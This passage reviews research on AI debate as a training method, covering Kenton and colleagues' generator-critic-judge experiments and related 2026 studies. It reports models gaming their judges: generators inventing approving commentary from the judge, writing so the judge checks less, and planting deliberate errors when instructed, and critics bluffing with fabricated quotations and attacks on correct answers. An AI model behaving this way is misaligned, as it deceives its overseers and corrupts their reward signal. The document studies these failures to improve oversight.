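Without a critic, the generator learned to add made-up commentary to its solutions, in which the judge or an opponent called Bob approved of its reasoning. The prompt mentions Bob, but he never appears in this baseline. About 90% of solutions contained such impersonations by 30% of the way through training, and almost all of them did by 60%. The generator also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed.

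In one example, a secretary receives nine letters during the day in numerical order. Each goes on top of a pile, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 is typed before lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. The generator counted 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, because each of letters 1 to 7 is either still in the pile or not, and it always placed letter 9 first after lunch. But letter 9 might already have been typed, or it might arrive at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the correct total is 704.

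After its mistake, the generator wrote a long series of invented reviews, which said that "Bob can't find flaws" and that the judge would find the answer an "easy win". The real judge repeated the argument step by step and accepted it. Its explanation put letter 9 last, although the generator had put it first, without flagging the difference.

The judge's visible responses also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training, even though its weights never changed. The generator had learned to write in a way that led the judge to check less.

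### What the critic learned

The generator did not develop these habits in debate, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The judge kept working through the solutions carefully.

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. In its better critiques, it pointed out steps the generator had skipped or claims the generator had not justified. In others, it complained about the problem's wording, such as whether "number" meant real or complex numbers. These complaints won occasional verdicts but seldom a majority of them.

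Most runs used a prompt that told the critic to be an "Honest Broker", confirming correct solutions and raising only errors that changed the answer. Kenton and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked for the strongest evidence against the solution. The critic ended up behaving the same way under both, because the reward overrode the instruction over many training steps.

The critic could still be very useful. One problem was to find the smallest possible product of two sums of ratios between three positive numbers, given that the two sums add up to 8. The generator reduced this to a cubic equation that had to have three positive roots. It found a condition that the equation must satisfy and took the most extreme case that the condition allows. The critic correctly replied, in a short paragraph, that the equation has only one real root in this case, so the three numbers do not exist. The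 generator's answer is about 15.86, while the true minimum is about 15.97. The judge checked the objection and rejected the solution.

The critic used much the same language against correct solutions. Its prompt had asked it to find the "single, outcome-changing error". In another debate, it claimed to have found such an error in a correct solution to a problem about logarithms, then misrepresented how the generator had handled a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

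Kenton and colleagues accept such false objections in principle, since they would discard the critic after training and keep only the generator's first answer. They compare the ideal critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who makes the strongest case available whether or not the client is guilty. The comparison is a little odd, since the critic attacks the solution, but they mean that the critic's honesty doesn't matter as long as the generator learns to be correct. They admit that the real critic fell short of even this standard. Alongside specific objections, it used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the judge had to rule against a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

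### Why the critic needs a word limit

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to find long arguments convincing. The generator's accuracy then collapsed, as one would expect when nearly every solution earns the same low reward.

Kenton and colleagues think the critic has an advantage because it speaks second. It can tailor its attack to a particular solution, while the generator has to write a solution that survives any attack. This could be good, since it forces the generator to be extremely convincing from the start. But the advantage doesn't improve accuracy if the critic can exploit it through length and emphasis alone.

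A limit of 50, 100 or 150 words was enough to keep the game balanced. Training went similarly under all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, without lowering the generator's accuracy. The limit does not apply to solutions or to the critic's private reasoning, so the critic can examine a solution at length before it writes.

The critic cannot explain some errors within the 150-word limit, especially to a judge weaker than itself. The judge may then accept a wrong answer, and training will reinforce it. This may not happen often on competition problems, because a wrong solution usually fails at one identifiable step. It could be a much bigger problem for a long research report, where an error may depend on several distant passages.

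The limit also weakens the case for debate as a general method. Kenton and colleagues write that "hacking the judge is probably the default result" unless something restrains the players. They found this limit by trial and error, and they could see that it worked because they had the correct answers. Without those answers, it would be harder to know whether a limit had balanced the game or only made the critic's tricks less obvious.

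### Adding a rebuttal for a weaker judge

A judge that can solve most problems itself doesn't depend much on what the debaters write. To make the judge rely on them more, Kenton and colleagues switched off its private reasoning and kept its visible responses below 50 words. They then compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), debate, and a longer debate in which the generator writes a rebuttal to the critique before the judge decides. The rebuttal also has a word limit, and it receives the same reward as the solution. The judge still decides whether the original answer was correct, so the generator cannot use the rebuttal to change its answer.

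With this weakened judge, the MCC was most stable in debates with a rebuttal and least stable under RLAIF. Validation accuracy was also highest with a rebuttal and lowest under RLAIF. Debate with a rebuttal and the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as ordinary debate with the standard judge. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, adding a rebuttal had made no difference, probably because that judge's verdicts already stayed reliable without one.

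The weakened judge's MCC in the rebuttal condition started lower than the standard judge's in ordinary debate, but the two declined at similar rates. The researchers infer that the speed of the decline may matter more than the level. A judge that makes many errors can still provide a useful reward if the generator does not get better at causing them, although learning will be slower.

Against the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed, making up quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem. In debates without a rebuttal, this easily swayed the judge. The critic's valid objections were mostly about copying mistakes. When the generator could reply, it turned to bold type and capital letters and accused the critic of bad faith.

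Even so, the replies seem to have directed the judge back to the mathematics. In one debate, the generator had correctly solved a problem about two numbers with xʸ = yˣ. The critic named no error and only urged the judge to look closely at a derivative. The generator replied that the derivative was standard and explained its use in the solution. The judge then checked the final calculation and accepted the answer.

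With the added turn, the researchers choose among three turns instead of two, so only about a third of the batch trains the original solution. Slower training of the generator could therefore explain part of the extra stability, as in the main comparison. The judge's renewed attention to mathematical detail suggests that the rebuttal itself also helped.

### Debaters with instructions to mislead

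The researchers also tested whether debate training could correct models that start out trying to deceive. They told the generator to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer, and suggested that it first solve the problem correctly in private and then plant one subtle error. In some runs with the weakened judge, they also told the critic to mislead by defending wrong solutions and attacking correct ones.

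At first the generator followed the instruction to give wrong answers, often clumsily. Its solutions jumped to unsupported conclusions, and once it wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could read it. Accuracy started far below its usual level. During training, the generator stopped following the instruction, and accuracy rose to about the same peak as without the misleading prompt, under both RLAIF and debate.

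Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was the easier way to win. If the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, planting an error reduces the model's reward, and a model that has worked out the correct answer in private only has to write it down. Debate kept its usual advantages in these runs, including a higher peak and a more stable MCC. With the weakened judge, the RLAIF generator took about 20% of training to abandon its instruction to mislead. It then began to hack the judge, though more slowly than a generator that had never received that instruction.

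The critic did not recover as the generator did. It continued to bluff and invent errors, which made the judge's verdicts worse, although the generator became about as accurate as it did against an ordinary critic. The two roles differed because the generator's instruction conflicted with its reward, while the critic's reward encourages attacking correct solutions, so training did not counteract that part of the critic's instruction.

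A prompt is only a mild test of resistance to misalignment, because training can quickly teach a model to ignore it. A model that learned to pursue some other goal in earlier training might be harder to correct, and two such models might cooperate to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues note that debate gives an accurate reward only if both players are trying to win, and they propose starting with models that are not already misaligned enough to collude.

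### Remedies without a critic

Before crediting the critic with the improvement, one might ask whether a simpler change to RLAIF would also work. Kenton and colleagues tried two.

In the first, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem and chose the one it considered better. The chosen solution earned a reward of 1 and the other earned 0. The researchers hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge harder to fool with an incorrect one. Instead, the generator learned to hack the judge faster than in ordinary RLAIF. The judge often preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness, and direct comparison efficiently trained the generator to appeal to those preferences.

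In the second, the generator had to divide its solution into short numbered steps, which should be easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary RLAIF and then fell faster. The researchers speculate that the model used too much of its capacity to follow the format.

In preliminary experiments, debates that allowed draws or used a frozen critic did no better than RLAIF. The experiments with single-player remedies were fairly small, and two failures do not rule out every alternative. But the failures make it less likely that the critic helped only by giving the judge a second text to compare or a shorter argument to check.

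### Learning to persuade generalises easily

Under RLVR, the generator earned much more reward on its training problems than on the validation problems. The difference was much smaller under RLAIF and debate, where a judge gives the reward. The generator may have learned a style of persuasion that works on any problem, since the judge's reward measures persuasion as well as mathematics. The small difference is therefore weaker evidence than usual that the generator learned mathematics that works on new problems.

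A further experiment, which repeated RLVR and RLAIF with only 20% of the training problems, supports this less comforting explanation. RLVR fitted the smaller set faster but did considerably worse on validation problems. RLAIF also did somewhat worse, but the gap between its training and validation rewards grew much less. A model can add an invented endorsement from the judge to any solution, whereas a mathematical technique may help with only a few kinds of problem.

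Kenton and colleagues do not claim to fully understand the difference, but they warn that if a judge is easy to fool on a small share of training problems, the model may learn tricks on those problems and use them on the others too. Removing most of the exploitable problems from a training set would then help less than one might expect.

### A critic with access to the truth

In the main experiments, the critic's reward stopped rising fairly early. The critic may have reached the limit of its ability to find errors, or it may have been able to find them but not convince the judge. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers froze the generator and trained only the critic, using the reference answers.

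In one version, the critic only had to classify each solution as right or wrong, earning a reward when it was correct, and it learned to do this reasonably well, including on validation problems. The critic improved only slowly in another version, where it earned a reward when the judge reached the right verdict and so had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

The model could therefore learn to recognise many errors, and its main difficulty was persuading the judge. The judge may keep its initial verdict too often, or its verdicts may vary too much for the critic to learn which arguments work. Either problem limits how much debate can achieve, because a correct objection trains the generator only if the judge accepts it. Either also helps explain the critic's tricks in the main experiments. If the truth persuades the judge only slightly more often than a confident bluff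 does, training does little to favour true objections.

### How far the results reach

The experiments give the clearest evidence so far that a critic can stop a generator from hacking a fixed judge. They provide less evidence about how much the generator improves. Its starting accuracy was slightly below 66.7%. RLAIF without an opponent raised that by at least six points, to 72.6%, and debate added another two points.

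Debate also needs more computation to make the same progress on the task. Half of the batch trains a critic that will not be used afterwards, generating critiques takes extra computation, and accuracy takes more steps to peak. The extra computation might be worthwhile for the stability when nobody can tell when to stop training. But if a developer can collect even a few hundred reliable answers, it may be more efficient to use RLAIF and stop when accuracy on those answers begins to fall.

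The focus on final answers makes the judge's task harder in one respect. In the prime-counting game from the 2018 proposal, Alice loses as soon as the judge catches her in one false count. Here, a generator with a faulty argument and a correct answer is supposed to win, so finding a flaw is not enough to decide the verdict. The judge may have to solve the problem itself, which debate was meant to make unnecessary. In the example with the cubic equation, the judge spent pages trying to find the true minimum, failed, and rejected the answer because of the flaw alone, although the answer was correct. Because only the answer is scored, the reported accuracy also includes solutions that reached the right result by bad reasoning.

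Outside researchers cannot easily check the results, because the problems and the training algorithm are proprietary. The judge came from the same family of models as the debaters and could solve about two thirds of the problems without help. A person supervising a far more capable system would be at a greater disadvantage than this judge and would have different blind spots.

Mathematics is an unusually favourable subject for debate because a judge can often test an objection by redoing a calculation. It has no such test for whether a summary is fair or a research plan is promising. On those tasks, a critic might gain more from sounding authoritative, and a word limit might no longer be enough to restrain it. Kenton and colleagues plan to try such tasks next, possibly by training a small model with a small judge and using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, in place of the answer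 key.

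## Whether the critic needs to be trained

Training the critic takes much of the compute in debate training and causes much of the difficulty. In the Google DeepMind experiments, it used half of each batch, made learning less stable and produced a critic so prone to bluffing that it needed a word limit. A critic that only follows a prompt would need less compute and could not get better at fooling the judge. Kenton and colleagues tried frozen critics, accessed through an API, in preliminary runs, and the results were similar to RLAIF or worse. They conclude that it is essential to train the critic together with the generator. But they report this result in a single sentence, without figures, and other work from 2026 gives reasons to doubt that it holds generally.

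### A critic that taught the judge to reject correct answers

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, as both generator and critic on the harder problems in MATH, a widely used set of competition problems. Kenton and colleagues discuss this experiment as concurrent work. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. In a second set of runs, the judge was the model that the debaters started from.

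Wells and colleagues tested two forms of debate. In the short form, the generator wrote a solution and the critic replied. The long form added a rebuttal from the generator and a final statement from the critic. They compared both with RLVR and with a form of consultancy in which the judge read only the generator's case for its own answer.

With the weak judge, generator accuracy on held-out problems rose under every method, and both forms of debate reached a final accuracy between those of consultancy and RLVR. With the stronger judge, the methods were hard to tell apart, because that judge could classify answers almost perfectly from the start and a critic could not help it much.

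The verdicts, however, got worse. After the first 50 steps of the long debates, the weak judge's accuracy dropped sharply because it rejected more and more correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, for example by insisting that a correct solution was not a complete proof. In the long debates, it learned to agree at first that the answer looked correct, then attack it in the final statement, when the generator could no longer reply. The stronger judge also started rejecting more correct answers, but the change was slower and smaller.

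The generator kept improving while its judge deteriorated, which is possible because advantages are relative to the group. A judge that is too harsh on everything can still reward correct answers more than wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, and half the answers in a group are correct. The average reward is 0.175, so correct answers get an average advantage of +0.125 and wrong ones −0.125. If 80% of all answers are correct, training still favours the correct answers, even though this judge reaches the right verdict only 43% of the time, compared with 80% for a judge that accepts everything.

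The harshness does weaken the signal. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones would give average advantages of +0.25 and −0.25 in the same group, so the critic in this example has halved the signal. If the judge rejected everything, no signal would be left, as probably happened in Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit. Wells and colleagues' critic may not have been harsh enough to make the judge reject everything.

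They blame two features of the game for the false critiques. The critic always gains when the judge rejects the solution, and it speaks last in both forms of debate. They suggest either penalizing the critic heavily whenever the generator can show that a critique is spurious, or having both players write their final statements at the same time.

Simultaneous statements would prevent the late reversal, but the critic would still gain by attacking correct answers. The penalty addresses that incentive more directly, but someone has to decide whether a critique is spurious, and the judge in this experiment was bad at this. The researchers are unsure whether such repairs would produce a robust game or only expose subtler failures.

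The accuracy results come from one random seed. The researchers also put more effort into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts, which could have helped debate. Kenton and colleagues say that the starting model could already solve most of these problems and judge most solutions to them. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited outputs to 768 tokens (several hundred words), artificially weakening the model so that it had room to improve.

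The experiment's main limitation for deciding whether the critic needs training is that it did not include a frozen critic. Accuracy was higher with a trained critic than with no critic, but a frozen critic might have done just as well, and it would not have learned to make those false critiques.

### Selecting arguments instead of training

Gould and colleagues (2026), at the research group Arcadia Alignment, compared a prompted critic with an optimized one without training either, using best-of-N selection to imitate the effect of training on each player. For every question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longer debates, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge then scored every exchange by the probability it gave to "yes" (the solution is correct) rather than "no".

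Given such a pool, there is no need to sample again to find out what best-of-n would select. Let N be the number of answers in the pool and rank them by the judge's score, so that rank N is the best and rank 1 the worst. If one draws n answers with replacement and keeps the highest-scoring one, the probability of ending up with the answer of rank r is

$$P(r) = \left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

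The first term is the probability that no draw ranks above r, and the second is the probability that every draw ranks below r. Their difference is the probability that r is the highest rank drawn.

Take a pool of four answers, three of them correct, and suppose that the judge gives its highest score to the wrong one.

| Number of draws (n) | Rank 4 (wrong) | Rank 3 | Rank 2 | Rank 1 | Generator accuracy |
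| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 43.8% | 31.3% | 18.8% | 6.3% | 56% |
| 4 | 68.4% | 25.4% | 5.9% | 0.4% | 32% |

Selecting from more draws makes the generator more convincing to the judge but less accurate, which is reward hacking on a small scale. If a critic exposed the wrong answer and the judge then ranked it last, the generator's accuracy with four draws would be 99.6% instead of 32%.

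Selection works the same way for the critic, except that it favors critiques that lead the judge to give a low score. The next example has two answers with three critiques each. The last two columns show the judge's expected score when the critic picks one critique at random and when it draws two and keeps the more damaging one.

| Answer | Judge's score after each critique | Random critique | More damaging of two |
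| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 0.70, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Wrong | 0.95, 0.95, 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

With the random critique, the wrong answer scores slightly higher than the correct one. Only one critique in three finds the error, but the stronger critic gives that critique more often, so the correct answer then scores higher. Optimizing the critic improves the generator's accuracy only if it changes the order of the answers in this way. A critic that lowers every score by the same amount doesn't change which answer the generator selects.

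The method lets researchers vary the pressure on each player separately, and it works on models whose weights they cannot train. But the full set of arguments for one question cost about $500 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas Wells and colleagues put the price of a whole 100-step training run with their smaller model at about $250.

### Adding a critic helped, optimizing it did not

Arcadia Alignment tested 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in the formal language Lean). The researchers chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 sometimes solved, but no more than 60% of the time. Sonnet 4.6 was the main debater, and Qwen3.6-35B was the main judge.

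Without a critic, selecting solutions by the judge's score raised accuracy on the grid puzzles by about 20 percentage points but lowered it on the programming problems. Adding a critic that was only prompted improved accuracy, and it counteracted judge hacking on the programming and Lean problems. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and grid puzzles but reduced it on the Lean problems.

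To check whether the extra text alone explained the gains, the researchers gave the generator a thinking budget as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on programming and grid puzzles, but the longer thinking budget did better on Lean.

Optimizing the critic made almost no difference. When the critic used the most damaging of ten critiques instead of a typical one, the change in generator accuracy was within the margin of error in all three domains. Optimizing the rebuttals made no clear difference either. The results were similar with other debaters and judges, and on another 30 questions that the researchers chose more randomly.

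The average hides differences between problems. Optimizing the critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, because the stronger critiques more often included an input on which the program fails. On another problem, even the strongest critiques included no such input, and optimizing the critic lowered accuracy. Selecting the most persuasive critique helps only if some critiques are persuasive because they are correct.

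In one example of a helpful critique, the program had to compute the expected number of moves a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree. A weak critique tried a tree with two leaves attached to a centre, calculated an answer of 6, and concluded that the program's formula happened to be right in this case. The judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique tried the same tree, calculated 4, and pointed out that the formula gives 6. The judge's estimate fell to zero.

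The correct answer is 5. The walk reaches one leaf on its first move. Every two moves after that, it returns to the centre and steps to a leaf again, with an even chance of reaching the other leaf, so it needs four more moves on average. The stronger critique was right that the program fails but gave the wrong value for the answer. The judge accepted it anyway, which helped in this case but would be dangerous with a critic trained to invent plausible calculations.

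### How much the null result can show

The researchers do not claim to have shown that optimizing the critic is useless. Stronger selection relies on fewer critiques from the pool, so the estimates are noisiest where the effect should be largest. With only 28 questions, the experiment could easily miss a benefit of a few points. On the programming problems with rebuttals, optimizing the critic seemed to help slightly, but the confidence interval was too wide to tell.

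A follow-up analysis in the comments on Arcadia Alignment's results separates the effect of averaging the judge's scores over many critiques from the effect of keeping only the most damaging critique. Averaging, which gives a more reliable estimate of how well a solution survives criticism, had a large effect. Keeping the most damaging critique had very little effect, except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

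The results for the "unoptimized" critic in these experiments are averaged over many critiques of each solution. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, each solution received only one critique, so its reward depended on whether that critique happened to find the error, even with eight verdicts on the exchange. A frozen critic would probably do worse under those conditions. Sampling several critiques of each solution and averaging the verdicts might recover some of the benefit without training the critic, but judging would take several times as much compute.

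Best-of-N is also a weak substitute for a long training run. If a model uses a trick in one of every thousand outputs, best-of-10 can select it at most about 1% of the time, however highly the judge scores it. Training can reach rare behaviour, such as the invented endorsements in Kenton and colleagues' RLAIF runs, through many small updates, each of which makes the next one easier. A trick learned on one problem can also spread to others during training, whereas best-of-N selects an output for each question separately.

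Arcadia Alignment's researchers reply that ten samples were enough to raise the generator's win rate by over 20 points and to produce judge hacking in some settings. This is fair evidence that the optimization had an effect, but it mostly shows that the generator can exploit a judge with no critic. The question is whether the generator can learn to exploit a particular frozen critic. The experiments stopped before it had clearly begun to, and the researchers suggest that optimizing the critic may start to help at that point.

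### When the critic knows more than the judge

A frozen critic can help only if it notices something the judge would have missed. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when this happens by pairing five stronger debaters with weaker judges from the same model families on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles. No model was trained. The generator wrote a solution, and the critic decided for itself whether to agree with it.

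Debate led to better verdicts from the judge than consultancy did in three of the five pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The best predictor of whether debate helped was how much better the critic was at classifying solutions as right or wrong than the judge was when it saw only the solution. The critic was clearly better in the three pairings where debate helped and about as good as the judge in the other two.

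For a pairing to succeed, the judge had to examine the critic's claims. In every pairing, the critic was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone was not enough. In one unsuccessful pairing, between OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, the judge checked the solution in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. With a critic, it tended to summarise what the critic said instead of working through the problem.

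With five pairings, the rule is only a reasonable hypothesis. Both unsuccessful pairings lacked a better critic and had a judge that checked less once a critic appeared, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two conditions. In a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems. The scores below are macro-F1 scores for the judge's verdicts.

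| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
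| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

The "solution only" column is the most relevant baseline for training, because it is how a judge normally scores answers in RLAIF. In this form of consultancy, the generator also writes speeches defending its solution, which made the judge much worse on mathematics. With the larger Qwen pairing, debate beats consultancy on mathematics by 15.5 points, but the solution-only baseline by only 4.9. For gpt-oss, the advantage on mathematics disappears. Debate comfortably beats both baselines on the grid puzzles, and on programming with the larger Qwen pairing.

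Further rounds of argument added little. On the more capable pairings, the judge did about as well with only the solution and the critic's opening statement as with the full argument. That agrees with Arcadia Alignment's finding that most of the benefit comes from adding a critic at all, although the rebuttal helped in two of Arcadia's three domains.

### Objections to the metric and the set-up

An F1 score measures how well a judge identifies one class of answer. For correct answers, using the four counts from the definition of MCC, it is

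$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

The score for wrong answers uses TN in place of TP, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. A judge that accepts every solution from a generator with 60.8% accuracy is right 60.8% of the time, but its macro-F1 is 0.378 because it never identifies a wrong answer.

A commenter on Elasky and colleagues' post objected that a judge can raise its F1 by dividing its verdicts more evenly, even if it is guessing. Consultancy makes judges agree with the generator, so consultancy might score worse for that reason alone. Elasky and colleagues agreed that the preprint had this gap and calculated the F1 of random guessing at each acceptance rate. For the larger Qwen pairing on programming, guessing would score 0.498 at the debate judge's rate and 0.487 at the consultancy judge's. That is a difference of about one point, while the measured difference was 14 points.

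They also gave plain accuracies. In the five cases they count as successes, debate improved judge accuracy over consultancy by between 2.5 and 10.9 points. The gains were also significant on Youden's J, which adds the share of correct answers the judge accepts to the share of wrong answers it rejects and subtracts 1, so that guessing always scores zero. This answers the objection fairly well. The improvement is real, but it is often smaller in plain accuracy than in the headline figures.

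The same commenter questioned whether the set-up was adversarial. The critic may agree with the generator, and both debaters can read the reasoning behind its choice, so the set-up resembles what the commenter called a "scaffolded grader", a judge helped by another model's assessment. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debate is not adversarial. They chose this design to allow a fair comparison with a consultant that is free to pick its own answer, and they plan to train models on both this game and one with opposed rewards.

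This second objection matters more for training. When a critic is free to agree, its decision to object is evidence that the solution is wrong. A critic rewarded with 1 − r soon objects to everything, so the fact that it objects is no longer evidence. The judge then has to evaluate what the critic says, and Elasky and colleagues found their judges fairly poor at that. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge correctly identified 87.5% of the cases where the critic was right and 46.6% of those where it was wrong. They suspect that the judges were mostly copying the critic's verdict. Copying is useful with an honest critic, but a critic trained to win would exploit it, much as Wells and colleagues' critic did.

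### What could explain the disagreement

The results may conflict less than they seem to. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, Sonnet 4.6 was considerably stronger than the judge from the start, so its critiques could help without training. In the Google DeepMind experiments, the generator started out slightly less accurate on the problems than the judge. If the frozen critics were about as capable as that starting model, Elasky and colleagues' rule would predict that they could not help. Training might then be necessary to make the critic stronger than the judge, as it already was in Arcadia Alignment's experiments. I prefer this explanation only because it fits all the published results. Nobody has tested it, and Kenton and colleagues do not identify their frozen critics.

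The length of training could also matter, because over thousands of updates a generator has time to learn which errors a frozen critic misses, and the critic cannot adapt. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) gives some evidence that critics go out of date, although its critics advise the generator instead of opposing it. A generator that had already undergone reinforcement learning solved 13.88 percentage points more search tasks with a critic trained alongside it, but only 2.00 points more with a critic trained with the generator's original version. Both critics were trained, so the difference probably comes from whether the critic had learned from the current generator's mistakes.

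The prompts may also have differed. Arcadia Alignment's prompt forbade the critic to concede, so the critic argued at least somewhat against every wrong solution. A frozen critic under Kenton and colleagues' "Honest Broker" prompt would have kept conceding as often as their trained critic did at first. A generator could then earn a high reward by writing wrong solutions that the critic was inclined to accept. If so, changing the prompt might have removed the apparent need to train the critic.

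Differences between the tasks are harder to assess. A critic can refute a program with one failing input, which a capable model may find without practice. An error in a long mathematical argument may be harder to locate and explain. But Kenton and colleagues' critic had more trouble convincing the judge than recognising wrong solutions. Practice against that judge could help, but it could also teach the critic to bluff.

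The judges also differed. Arcadia Alignment's main judge answered with a single word and no reasoning, which made it more dependent on the critic. Letting it reason on the programming problems improved its performance without a critic, but optimizing the critic still made no clear difference, so the type of judge is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### An experiment that could settle it

The obvious experiment is to train the same generator on the same problems with the same judge and change only the critic.

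| Critic | What it adds to the condition above it |
| --- | --- |
| None (RLAIF) | |
| Frozen copy of the starting model | Objections from an untrained critic |
| Frozen critic from the end of an earlier debate run | Skill at criticising and persuading |
| Critic in training, with its own weights | The ability to adapt to the generator |
| Critic in training, with the generator's weights | Any benefit from practising both roles |

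The last comparison is necessary because Kenton and colleagues' model played both roles. Learning to find errors may have made it better at writing solutions, which would look like a benefit of having an adaptive opponent.

All the conditions would need the same learning rate and the same number of solutions per update. Otherwise, the generator in one condition might hack the judge later only because it was learning more slowly. The conditions would also need the same prompts and word limits, several random seeds, and problems that the starting model cannot already solve. Wells and colleagues estimate $250 per run, so three seeds of each condition would cost under $4,000, though harder problems with longer solutions would cost more.

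The runs should continue until the generator without a critic is clearly hacking the judge, and preferably for some time after that, because a frozen critic might look as good as one that keeps training when accuracy peaks, then fail later. If the frozen critic's generator earns rising reward while its accuracy falls, and a newly trained critic can win against that generator by pointing out real errors, the critic needs to keep learning. If the skilled frozen critic holds accuracy steady for as long as the one that keeps training, developers could train a critic once, check it for bluffing and reuse it. If the untrained copy does equally well, they could skip critic training and use the computation for the generator.

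## Training the judge as well as the debaters

Most of the judges described so far were frozen, so the debaters could exploit the same weaknesses throughout training. Training the judge can remove such weaknesses, but it requires a way to identify which of the judge's verdicts were wrong.

The usual solution is to use questions with known answers, as in Radhakrishnan's reading experiments. But a developer who has the answers could use them to reward the generator directly, as in RLVR, and so needs another reason to train a judge. The developer may hope the judge will also work on questions without known answers, or may want solutions that are correct and that people can check.

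The judge also has to learn from the arguments that the current debaters produce. Suppose that, at first, solutions that end by double-checking the arithmetic are correct 90% of the time and other solutions only 60% of the time. A judge trained on these solutions learns to favour double-checking. The generator then learns to add a double-check to every solution, including the wrong ones. Double-checking no longer distinguishes correct solutions from wrong ones, but the judge can learn this only from new solutions.

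Where nobody knows the answers, the judge cannot reliably learn from its own verdicts. If a debater fooled it, the false answer would enter the training data labelled as correct, and the judge would become more confident in its mistake. People can supply verdicts instead. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict people's verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. They argued that this model could be less capable than the debaters, since judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. Comparing the model's verdicts with a person's on the same debates would show how well the two agree, but not whether either is right. The model will also learn to reproduce the mistakes in the human verdicts it is trained on.

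### Debates about images

The experiment in the 2018 paper used MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that had to name the digit after seeing only a few pixels. With four random pixels, it was right 48.2% of the time. When two debaters that could see the whole image took turns choosing the pixels, each trying to convince the judge of its own answer, the judge's accuracy rose to 85.2%. With six pixels, it rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

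Random pixels are a weak baseline, because a single agent choosing pixels without an opponent might have done as well as the debaters. In August 2026, other researchers ran an improved version of the experiment that included this comparison. They divided each image into 36 cells and let the judge see four. In both setups, a generator names a class, such as the digit 3. In consultancy, the generator chooses all four cells. In debate, it chooses two and a critic chooses the other two.

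The researchers used MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They also made a "whitened" version of each dataset by removing simple statistical differences between the classes, so that a classifier that only adds up weighted pixel values can do no better than guessing.

None of the agents needed training. With so few cells, a computer can work out every possible debate and choose the move that gives the best result against the opponent's best reply, which is called minimax play. This comes close to the perfect play that the theory of debate assumes, so badly trained debaters cannot explain a disappointing result.

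#### Perfect players against a frozen judge

The first judge learned to classify images from random cells and was then frozen. The first column below gives its accuracy on a single random set of four cells. The other columns give generator accuracy, which the researchers call selection accuracy.

| Images | Judge, one random set | Average over all sets | Strongest consultant | Strongest debaters (four turns) |
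| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, whitened | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

The strongest consultant looks for the class and the four cells that make the judge most confident, and these are often unusual cells that mislead it. A critic prevents this because it can answer two misleading cells with two that reveal the mistake. Generator accuracy was 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points higher in debate than in consultancy.

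This result looks less impressive beside the "average over all sets" column, which gives the accuracy of a consultant that doesn't select its evidence. This consultant names the class to which the judge gives the highest average probability over all 58,905 ways to choose four cells out of 36. The judge's errors on different sets largely cancel out, so the consultant's answer is much better than the judge's guess from any one set. Debate was barely more accurate than this consultant on three of the six datasets and less accurate on the others.

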